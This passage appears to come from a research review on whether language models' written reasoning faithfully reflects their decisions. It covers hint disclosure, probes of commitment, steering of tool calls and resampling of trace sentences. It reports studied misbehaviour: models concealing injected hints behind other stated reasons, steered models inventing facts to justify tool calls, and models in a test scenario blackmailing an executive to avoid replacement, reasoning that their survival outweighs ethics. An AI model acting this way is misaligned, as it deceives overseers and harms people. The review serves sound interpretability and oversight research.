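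Cornish and Rogers measured rechecking from phrases such as "double-check" and from alternative arrangements in the text. They note that this measure shows only what R1 claimed to do, and that the underlying computation may not have changed in the same way. A weaker hint, in which the user merely thought the answer was A, produced no statistically significant change in rechecking. The result for the stronger hint still shows that a researcher who looks only at changed answers can miss an effect on how the model works.

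### Asking for an explanation afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the hint in the model's reasoning. They asked models for lists with a nearly certain entry, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always includes Einstein. Their method, Thought Injection, adds a sentence to the trace as if the model had written it. The extreme version is an instruction to avoid Einstein because he is human and the model hates humans. In the plausible version, the reason is that pseudoscientific groups misuse his name. The model then continued reasoning and answered, and the researchers asked why it had left Einstein out.

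They used 50 such questions and ran each 100 times per model and type of hint. Without a hint, more than 99% of lists included the expected entry.

| Model | Hint | Lists that kept the expected entry | Explanations that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
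| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |

The injected sentence clearly changed the answers, but the models usually gave other reasons, such as a wish to represent different fields of science. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 runs with a hint, which would include runs where the list still mentioned Einstein. If every disclosure came from a list that left out the expected entry, R1's rate for plausible hints would rise from 35% to about 63%. For extreme hints it would rise only from 5% to 7%, so disclosure of those hints is low with or without this correction.

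The experiment shows a problem with questioning models afterwards. Someone reading the original trace would see the reason in the injected sentence, but the model's later explanation leaves it out, much as Ericsson and Simon would expect of a person. The comparison is imperfect because the model didn't write the sentence and may reject an outburst about hating humans as an error. Qwen3-235B's much higher rate of disclosing plausible reasons fits this explanation.

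Hao and colleagues suggest a tendency to please the user. In Qwen3-8B, activations during the explanations correlated with patterns associated with flattery (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). Researchers would need to compare these activations with those during honest explanations to show that the patterns are specific to cover-ups.

### Reporting learned preferences

Other evidence suggests that models can accurately describe how they make some kinds of decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models on example choices that followed randomly generated weights for each feature of the options. A model choosing between flats might learn to give natural light a high weight and kitchen size a low one. The researchers measured the weights from the model's choices, then asked the model how heavily it would weigh each feature. The models' reports were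 reasonably accurate. Further training made them more accurate, including for preferences the models had before the experiment.

Nisbett and Wilson objected that people may explain their choices using common knowledge. Random weights address this objection because a model couldn't infer them from common knowledge about flats, so an accurate report must depend on something it acquired in training. But the reports described a general tendency. A model could correctly report that it gives weight to natural light and still fail to detect that the order of the flats had decided one particular choice.

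### Omissions and false attributions

Zhou and colleagues count two kinds of error. An omission is a failure to credit information that changed the answer, and a false attribution is credit for information that didn't. They count both because a model could avoid every omission by crediting everything in its prompt. If the parcel agent always wrote that it had relied on the neighbour's remark, its explanation would be as uninformative as if it never mentioned the remark. Their balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never gives credit scores 50%.

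The researchers gave models trivia questions with a user's suggested answer and had them end each response with a line naming what they had relied on. Nine of eleven leading commercial and open models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also named suggestions that had not influenced their answers.

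| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 14% | 14% | 86% |

The GPT models answered a larger set of questions than the one used for these Qwen results, so small differences between the GPT and Qwen scores mean little. On the larger set, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 79%, still above every leading model without that training.

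Zhou and colleagues reran the model without the user's suggestion to find out whether the suggestion had changed its answer. They then corrected the last line of each response to match what they found and trained the model on the corrected responses, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. To check whether the model had only learned to credit the user whenever its answer matched the suggestion, they looked only at matching answers, where that rule would score 50%. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on these rose from 49% to 77%, so it had learned to distinguish some suggestions that changed its answer from others that merely agreed with it.

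The skill transferred only partly to other sources of information. Training a Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its balanced accuracy at crediting tool results from 72% to 53%. After training on four types of information, including tool results, the model reached 84% on tool results but hardly improved on notes in the developer's instructions, which weren't among the four.

Zhou and colleagues' definition also counts some real effects as no influence. The note confirming R1's answer made R1 check less, but R1 would have given the same answer without it. Under that definition, R1 was right not to credit the note, whereas Cornish and Rogers consider the omission unfaithful. A developer who wants to know whether the user's suggestion decided the answer needs Zhou and colleagues' standard, but someone investigating why an agent skipped a safety check needs the one Cornish and Rogers use.

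A model can disclose an influence in its trace but not in its answer, which may be all that a user sees. In Young's keyword counts, models acknowledged the hint in about 88% of traces and 29% of final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50% in the final line.

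Training the final line instead can make it disagree with the trace. Qwen3-8B often drafts the line in its reasoning before writing it in the answer. After training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of responses that included a draft, up from 2%. The disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right, so a developer would still have to rerun the question without the suggestion.

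## Whether the decision is made before the reasoning is written

A trace can name all the right evidence and still mislead a reader about when the model decided. The parcel agent might write two paragraphs weighing the snow against the spare day, even though it would have answered "yes" before the first word and nothing it wrote was going to change that answer. To find out when a model decided, researchers stop at many points in a trace and estimate at each one what the final answer will be.

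### Three ways to date a decision

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied three methods side by side to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the models answered multiple-choice questions with options A to D.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations in one layer, up to the chosen point | A probability for each option |
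| Forced answering | The prompt and the trace up to that point, then the opening words of an answer | The model's own probability for each option |
| Monitor | The question, the options and the text of the trace so far | One option, or "N/A" |

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, identified R1's eventual answer 32% of the time, barely better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The researchers' attention probe instead predicts the answer from a weighted average of the activations of every token so far, with the weights learned in training. It can therefore use information from a single word even fifty sentences later. The researchers trained it on traces cut at random points and labelled with R1's eventual answer. On new questions it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace.

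Forced answering needs no training. The researcher cuts the trace short, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and starts the answer in the required format so that the next token should be a letter. The model's probabilities for the four letters show what it would choose at that point.

The monitor is a second language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, which receives only text. It is instructed to look for cues such as "so this seems correct", not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the trace does not yet show a preference for an option.

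Accuracy here means agreement with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative when the probe and forced answering predict that answer well before the monitor does. The term refers to a mismatch between the text and the activations and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

The researchers used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted both models' final answers well from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved at more similar rates.

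One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before R1 had written anything, the probe assigned option B a probability of more than 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

Boppana and colleagues measured this difference with a performativity rate, which is the slope of the monitor's accuracy over a trace minus the slope of the probe's. If the monitor's accuracy climbed steadily from 30% to 90% and the probe's from 80% to 95%, the slopes would be 0.60 and 0.15, and the rate would be 0.45. For R1, the rate was 0.42 on MMLU-Redux and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with rates of 0.44 and 0.23. Because the rate depends only on slopes, a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a rate of zero.

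A weaker probe could explain some of the contrast, because the researchers trained their probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where average accuracy fell to 68% for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b. But forced answering, which involves no training, gave the same pattern, as did a comparison across model sizes on the same MMLU-Redux questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The contrast therefore seems to depend at least partly on how hard the questions are for the particular model.

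I would put less weight on the size of the early gap between probe and monitor.

The monitor was instructed not to use its own knowledge, whereas the other two methods could draw on everything the model had computed from the question. Someone who knows the subject could predict most of R1's answers to recall questions without seeing a trace, because R1 is usually right. The gap shows that no answer had yet appeared in the text, but it does not establish that the model had already chosen one.

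### "Wait" and other signs of hesitation

Traces often contain changes of course, marked by phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". These would look like a habit of style if they were just as common when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. Boppana and colleagues therefore separated out the traces in which the probe gave its top option a probability of at least 90% at every step, which were 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux. Those traces had about 2 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

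According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The rates support a weaker claim, since hesitation was still about half as common in the confident traces. The confident traces probably also came from easier questions, which give a model less to reconsider.

Within a trace, written reconsiderations did not consistently follow shifts in the model's internal prediction. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, then checked the following ten steps for a reconsideration. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially when the researchers altered the size of the window or the shift. So a "wait" is some evidence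 that the question was difficult for the model, but not that its internal prediction has just moved.

### How much reasoning a probe can save

If the answer is settled early, a developer could stop the model there and save the remaining tokens. Published figures for R1 differ between the conference version of *Reasoning Theater* and the summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the paper's researchers work.

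| Where the figure appears | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | Up to 80% | Up to 30% |
| Body of the paper | 68%, stopping at 95% confidence | 50%, stopping at 80% confidence |
| Company summary | 68%, stopping at 95% confidence | 33%, stopping at 95% confidence |

The 50% and 33% figures for GPQA-Diamond are compatible because a lower threshold stops the model sooner. The abstract gives no threshold for its 80%, so the 68% is safer to quote. Goodfire reports that at 95% confidence, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and all of it on GPQA-Diamond. The corresponding savings for gpt-oss-120b were 61% on MMLU-Redux and 26% on GPQA-Diamond.

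### Locating the commitment point

Multiple-choice questions make dating easy, because there are only four answers to track. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, extended forced answering to open-ended maths and logic problems. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment point is the sentence with the largest increase:

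$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model is working out which day the parcel will arrive.

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday | 0.30 | No guess |
| 1 | Thursday | 0.35 | No guess |
| 2 | Saturday | 0.70 | Intermediate guess |
| 3 | Saturday | 0.45 | No guess |
| 4 | Friday | 0.95 | Final guess |
| 5 | Friday | 0.97 | Final guess |

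The biggest increase, 0.50, comes with the fourth sentence. An answer counts as a guess if its confidence is above the midpoint between the first and last values, which is 0.635 here. By this measure, the model had a real but temporary preference for Saturday.

Every trace has a largest increase in confidence, so its existence alone doesn't show that the model committed to an answer at that point. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests an abrupt change rather than a gradual build-up. Confidence then stayed above the midpoint in every trace the researchers analysed. When they altered a fifth of the numbers written after the commitment point, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs.

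The position of the commitment point varied mainly with the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the commitment point as before it.

That emphasis on the model seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that difficulty mattered most. But Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. This removed the easy questions on which early answers are most common, so their results can't show how much difficulty matters across the full range.

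The same filter makes the study useful evidence against the idea that reasoning is generally for show, because it kept only traces in which the model's immediate answer was wrong and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least half. Many of these traces also contained intermediate guesses that the model later dropped. An observer who took the guess of Saturday as the decision would have dated the decision too early and got the day wrong. Traces with dropped guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others.

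### Internal commitment and stated answers in nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked how often the internal signal and the text agree on whether the model has reached its answer. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems.

The researchers used the logit lens for the internal signal. A network normally converts activations into token probabilities only after its last layer, but the logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer. At each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. For the text, they checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the trace so far.

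Suppose the internal signal in a ten-step trace passes 0.3 at step 3, and the text first contains the answer at step 8. The two agree on steps 1 and 2, when neither shows the answer, and on steps 8 to 10, when both do, so agreement is 50%. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, agreement averaged 61.9%.

The 61.9% average is a poor guide to any particular model and task because scores vary widely. Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on ProsQA, a planning task, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 27B scored 12.8% on that same task.

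The agreement score is also weaker evidence about decisions than it first appears, because both measurements track the correct answer, not the model's own choice. A model would score 100% if it confidently picked a wrong option, never mentioned the right one and gave it little probability throughout. The measurements can also disagree because a trace that begins by listing all the options contains the correct answer from the first step, long before the model favours it.

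Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common type, at 58% of the 168,302 mismatches they flagged, was steps where the internal signal hardly changed while the text continued. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on an answer. This fits their finding that the committed answer never changed during such steps in a sample of 314 traces. But a signal can also be flat because it is low. A step where the text has mentioned the right option but the model still gives it little probability would also fit this type.

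Their results conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, in which Boppana and colleagues found that text and activations moved together on the harder questions. Across five of the models, the agreement score tended to be lowest where written reasoning raised accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. Much of that correlation comes from ProsQA, and a rank correlation was weaker (−0.25) and not statistically significant. The two papers also use different measures, since a monitor can detect that a trace favours an answer before the trace states it. It is too early to assume that a trace is a better guide to when the model decided just because the problem is hard.

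### Decisions to call a tool

An agent's first decision is often whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that decision before the model had written any reasoning. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. The first, When2Call, includes requests that need a tool, requests the model can answer directly, requests that lack necessary information, and requests that no available tool can satisfy. The second, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), includes requests that come with a suitable tool and requests that come only with unsuitable ones.

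The researchers applied a linear probe to the activations just before the first reasoning token and measured how often it scored a case that ended in a tool call higher than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The probe exceeded 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and 95% in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

The score dropped about 5% of the way into the trace and returned to nearly 100% by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that their probe reads one token at a time. Just before the reasoning starts, that token is always at the end of the prompt, but 5% of the way in it could be any word. *Reasoning Theater* found that single-token probes do badly inside a trace even when the answer can be found across many tokens. The drop could therefore reflect where the model stores the information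 rather than doubt about what to do.

The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated predictions would agree about 51% of the time if each favored a tool call in 57% of cases, the share of When2Call cases labeled as needing one. The early prediction is clearly informative, but up to a fifth of predictions may still have changed by the end of the reasoning.

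### From decodable to decided

Before the first reasoning token, the model has processed only the prompt and has not yet sampled any tokens. If a researcher runs the same prompt 100 times, the activations at that point are identical apart from tiny rounding differences. Suppose the model calls the carrier's tool in 60 of those runs. No probe of these activations could do better than predict a 60% chance of a call each time, because whatever separates the 60 runs from the other 40 happens later.

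A probe at this point therefore predicts the decision from the prompt, but it can also use the model's own processing of that prompt. To measure that advantage, a researcher could train a separate text classifier on the same prompts and the model's past decisions. The classifier's accuracy might be high, because some When2Call prompts list no tools at all, and in the BFCL set a rough comparison of the request with the tool descriptions would predict many of the decisions. If the classifier matched the probe, the probe's success might only mean that some kinds of prompt usually lead to a tool call. If the probe did better, the model's activations would contain information about its tendencies that the classifier could not get from the text.

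Neither *Therefore I am. I Think* nor *Reasoning Theater* reports that comparison. Boppana and colleagues did train a probe on random labels, and they take its near-chance score as a sign that their real probe wasn't working out the answers by itself. But random labels follow no rule, so a probe trained on them would score near chance on new questions whether or not the real probe was solving part of the task.

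Even a perfect prediction from the prompt would not establish that the model had decided before writing its reasoning. Anyone with a calculator can predict that a competent model will answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24, but the model may need its written steps to get there. Forced answering provides better evidence because it shows that the model could already give the answer. However, Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add to force an answer push the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate.

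A more demanding test would let the model continue freely from one point in a trace many times, say 50. If all 50 continuations end in the answer the model gave when forced to answer at that point, it had effectively already decided. If 30 do, it was only leaning toward that answer. Boppana and colleagues note that this test could take a prohibitive amount of compute for long traces from very large models.

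### What steering adds

A researcher can also change the signal and watch the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before reasoning for cases that ended in a tool call, $\mu_+$, and for cases that didn't, $\mu_-$. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and they added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ as the model ran:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

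In activation steering, a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. The table gives the share of 100 decisions that flipped at the greatest strength tested, with reasoning on.

| Model and benchmark | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
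| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, and a second table lists the first figure as 45%, not 49%. As a control, the researchers steered with similar strength along a direction that separates true from false statements in an unrelated task, and no decisions flipped. So the effect is specific to the tool-call direction, which a successful probe alone could not show.

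The pushes were very large. A push of $\alpha = 1$ would move the average case without a tool call to the average position of cases with one, but the smallest strength tested was 4. At that strength, 3% to 16% of decisions flipped with reasoning on. The highest figures in the table come from a strength of 30. These results show that the direction can control the choice, but not that differences of ordinary size do.

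Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model both while it processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering may have worked by changing the early state, the reasoning or the final choice of action. To isolate the effect of the early state, they would need to steer only before the reasoning starts and then let the model write without steering.

The Qwen3-4B results are weak evidence that the reasoning was involved in the decisions. With reasoning switched off, the same strongest push flipped only 18% to 29% of decisions. If the choice were fixed in advance and the trace had no effect on it, removing the trace should have made little difference. This isn't conclusive, because longer outputs also give the push more tokens to act on.

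A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, it wrote that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it noted the same mismatch, concluded that it should therefore set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models classified the steered responses. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they gave the same classification to 58 of the 62 responses that steering had flipped to a tool call. Both classified 53 of those 58 as containing invented facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call.

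Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalising a decision that the steering had already imposed. The invented reasons certainly don't reveal the steering, but they could still have been part of how it worked. The steering could have made the model write a bad argument, which then led to the call.

Li and colleagues intervened on answers instead of tool calls, by removing the direction associated with the correct answer's token. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, where 55% of answers to 20 problems switched between right and wrong. This figure is for whichever intervention strength had the greatest effect. The change was largest in late layers, where the direction almost directly affects the probability of writing that token. Suppressing an answer at that stage shows that the model needs the direction to output the answer, but doesn't show when the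 model chose it.

### Leanings that change

R1 reversed an early leaning in one trace, where it had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's prediction was option B, which would be right for Python 2, and its confidence passed 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A monitor set to stop the model when the probe reached 90% would have stopped it on the wrong option.

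An agent has more chances to change its decision than a model answering a quiz, because it receives new facts as it works. The parcel agent may lean towards "yes" before it looks anything up, because most parcels arrive on time. A probe that accurately detected this leaning could predict most of the agent's answers across thousands of deliveries. But the leaning can't reflect the carrier's status, which isn't in the prompt. A developer could test how firm the leaning is by keeping the prompt the same and having the tool report that the carrier has lost the parcel. Scalena and colleagues did not include tool-using tasks, and they caution that such tasks may not have a single commitment point.

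## Whether the written deliberation determines the choice

A model may settle on an answer halfway through its trace because of what it has written so far, or for reasons that never appear in the text. Researchers can't tell which by finding the point where the answer stops changing. They have to change the text and see what the model does next.

| Intervention | In the parcel example |
|---|---|
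| Deletion | Remove the sentence about snow |
| Rewriting | Replace it with "The roads will be clear" |
| Resampling | Cut the trace just before that sentence and let the model write new continuations, perhaps 100 of them |
| Transplant | Combine this parcel's prompt with the opening of a trace about another parcel |

After the edit, the researcher either makes the model answer at once or lets it continue reasoning. An immediate answer shows what the edited text supports. Letting the model continue is closer to ordinary use, but the model may write the deleted idea again.

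### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose the parcel agent writes, "This Friday is a public holiday, so the carrier won't deliver." A few lines later it adds, "With no Friday deliveries, the parcel has to arrive on Thursday." The model worked out from the date that Friday is a holiday, which isn't stated in the prompt or the tool results. Heavy snow is likely on Thursday, so the agent answers "no". A researcher then deletes sentences from the reasoning and asks for an immediate answer.

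| Sentences left in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | No |
| Only the first | No |
| Only the second | No |
| Neither | Yes |

If two sentences in a trace mention the same holiday, and either is enough for the model to reach its answer, a test that deletes one sentence at a time would score both as unnecessary. The same would happen with two news pages that report the same closure. An unchanged answer shows only that the model could reach it from the prompt and the rest of the trace. Deleting sentences in pairs would solve the holiday example, but a trace of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and the test would still fail if the model had mentioned the holiday three times.

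### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied single deletions to 16 models on up to six tasks. They asked each model to reason step by step and split its response into sentences. For each sentence, they gave the model the question again with all the other sentences and asked for an answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share that, shown alone with the question, produced the original answer. Their overall score is

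$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The table shows results for judging whether film reviews are positive and solving school maths problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
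| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, while o4-mini and R1 use theirs. They reject redundancy as an explanation for the low scores. They argue that if a model has $k$ separate lines of reasoning that each lead to the answer, necessity can't exceed $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at least 1,000 lines of reasoning about one film review. But their inequality implies at most 1,000, and two would be enough to produce a low score. For example, the parcel trace states the holiday only twice, and neither sentence counts as necessary.

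The high scores look doubtful for a different reason. A review has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match o4-mini's original answer half the time. When o4-mini was given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it matched that answer only 1.6% of the time. It seems unlikely that any use of reasoning would make a capable model reverse itself so reliably. More likely, o4-mini often returned no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted this as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty caught one scoring error, on a task of sorting news stories by topic, and correcting it cut Claude's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

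The same doubt applies to Basu and Chakraborty's third category, "scaffolding", in which writing steps helps but no particular step matters. Their main example is Kimi K2.5, which judged 79% of reviews correctly with written steps and 3% without. It judged none correctly when the direct question was put in three other formats. A model that couldn't judge reviews would still guess about half of them correctly, so scores this low cast doubt on their conclusion that Kimi can't judge a review without reasoning.

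GPT-5.4's low necessity is less surprising. If a reviewer calls a film "very, very slow", a model that can still read the review doesn't need a sentence explaining that slowness is bad. Reviews with conflicting evidence are more like decisions under uncertainty. On artificial reviews with a single cue, necessity was 3% for Claude, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for gpt-oss-120b. With conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it rose to 35%, 28% and 30%. When the evidence is nearly balanced, it favors the answer by a smaller margin, so removing one sentence is more likely to change the answer.

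### Letting the model write a replacement

Deleting text from a trace leaves a gap that the model would not have produced, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling instead in *Thought Anchors*. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, using ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that reached the correct answer and one that didn't. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

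At each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began just before it, so that the model wrote something new in its place. The model often repeats the same idea in other words, so they counted only replacements that differed enough in meaning. They then compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions:

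$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the share of continuations ending in answer $a$ when the sentence stays, and $p(a)$ is the share when a different sentence replaces it. If the parcel agent answers "no" in 80% of continuations with the sentence about snow and in 50% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

Resampling and forced answering give different results about which sentences matter most. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence, calculations changed its answer the most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

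In one example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with 20, because each of the five digits converts to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110 without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply. Forced answering didn't reveal this sentence's importance, because the model had started the calculation but didn't yet have the result.

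This method can still fail in the holiday example. If the researcher resamples the second sentence about the holiday, the first remains in the trace, and if they resample the first, the model may still mention the holiday later. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle answers that several steps could each have produced.

### Ideas that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed the second difficulty, that a removed idea can reappear later in a continuation. When it did, they resampled from that point, and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. The number of rounds needed is the idea's resilience. They then measured the idea's importance using only continuations in which it never returned.

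They applied this to a test scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it faces replacement and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival outweighs ethics, took only about one to four rounds to eliminate. Removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two nearly equal options, an importance of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

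Macar and colleagues infer that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail and that the sentences about it are more like rationalisations. The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first, because the prompt still contains the threat of replacement, and a model could respond to it without writing about it. The method also removes an idea only from the chosen sentence onwards, so any earlier statement of it stays in the trace.

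The researchers also inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concern or alternative options into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the final choice. When the researchers instead sampled possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The model seems to easily ignore or correct sentences that don't fit their surroundings, so an edit that doesn't change the choice is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

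### Carrying a hidden hint in the text

Transplants can show whether a trace passes on an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues returned to the hint about a professor's opinion and chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 points more common. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue 100 times from the trace's first sentence, 100 times from its first two sentences, and so on.

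As more of the trace was inserted, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually without a jump at any one sentence. So the text carried the bias to a model that had never seen the hint. Any trace that ends in a wrong answer might have some of this effect, even without a hint, but the hint also changed how the model reasoned. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in hinted traces, which suggests that the model reconsidered less often.

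An unfaithful trace might not mention the professor, but its sentences could still be part of how the professor's opinion changed the answer. Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants with identical CVs and different names. Some remarks, such as that an applicant was overqualified, strongly affected its decision. The names changed which remarks the model made, and these changes help explain its biases, although models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

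### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

A trace about a game describes possible future moves, so researchers can ask how many moves ahead the written analysis affects the choice. In Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row tournament, models took turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and each pair played four games. The 14 models with complete traces wrote 9,696 traces in 1,092 games. GPT-5 extracted trees of moves from these traces, with the playing model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, the playing model's answers at depth 3, and so on.

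To predict a choice from a tree, Chen and colleagues also needed a value for each position. They used a score $h$, a weighted sum of how close each player's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours in a row each player has. They fitted the weights to each model's moves, then compared four rules for using the scores. Two of these rules are the full-tree and next-move accounts described earlier, and they call the next-move account myopic.

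Suppose a trace includes two moves, X and Y. The position right after X scores 3, and the one right after Y scores 2. The trace also includes two replies to X, which lead to positions scoring 1 and −2, and one reply to Y, which leads to a position scoring 1.5. A third legal move, Z, scores 3.5 but is not in the trace.

| Rule | How it values a move | X | Y | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | Works back from the last positions in the trace, assuming each player picks the best option | −2 | 1.5 | Y |
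| Myopic | Scores the position right after the move | 3 | 2 | X |
| Discount, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Averages the two values above | 0.5 | 1.75 | Y |
| No-tree | Scores every legal move, mentioned or not | 3 | 2 | Z |

In the discount rule, the value of a position where the opponent moves next is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ is each position that the trace considers next. When the model moves next, the maximum replaces the minimum. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the full-tree rule, and setting it to 0 gives the myopic rule.

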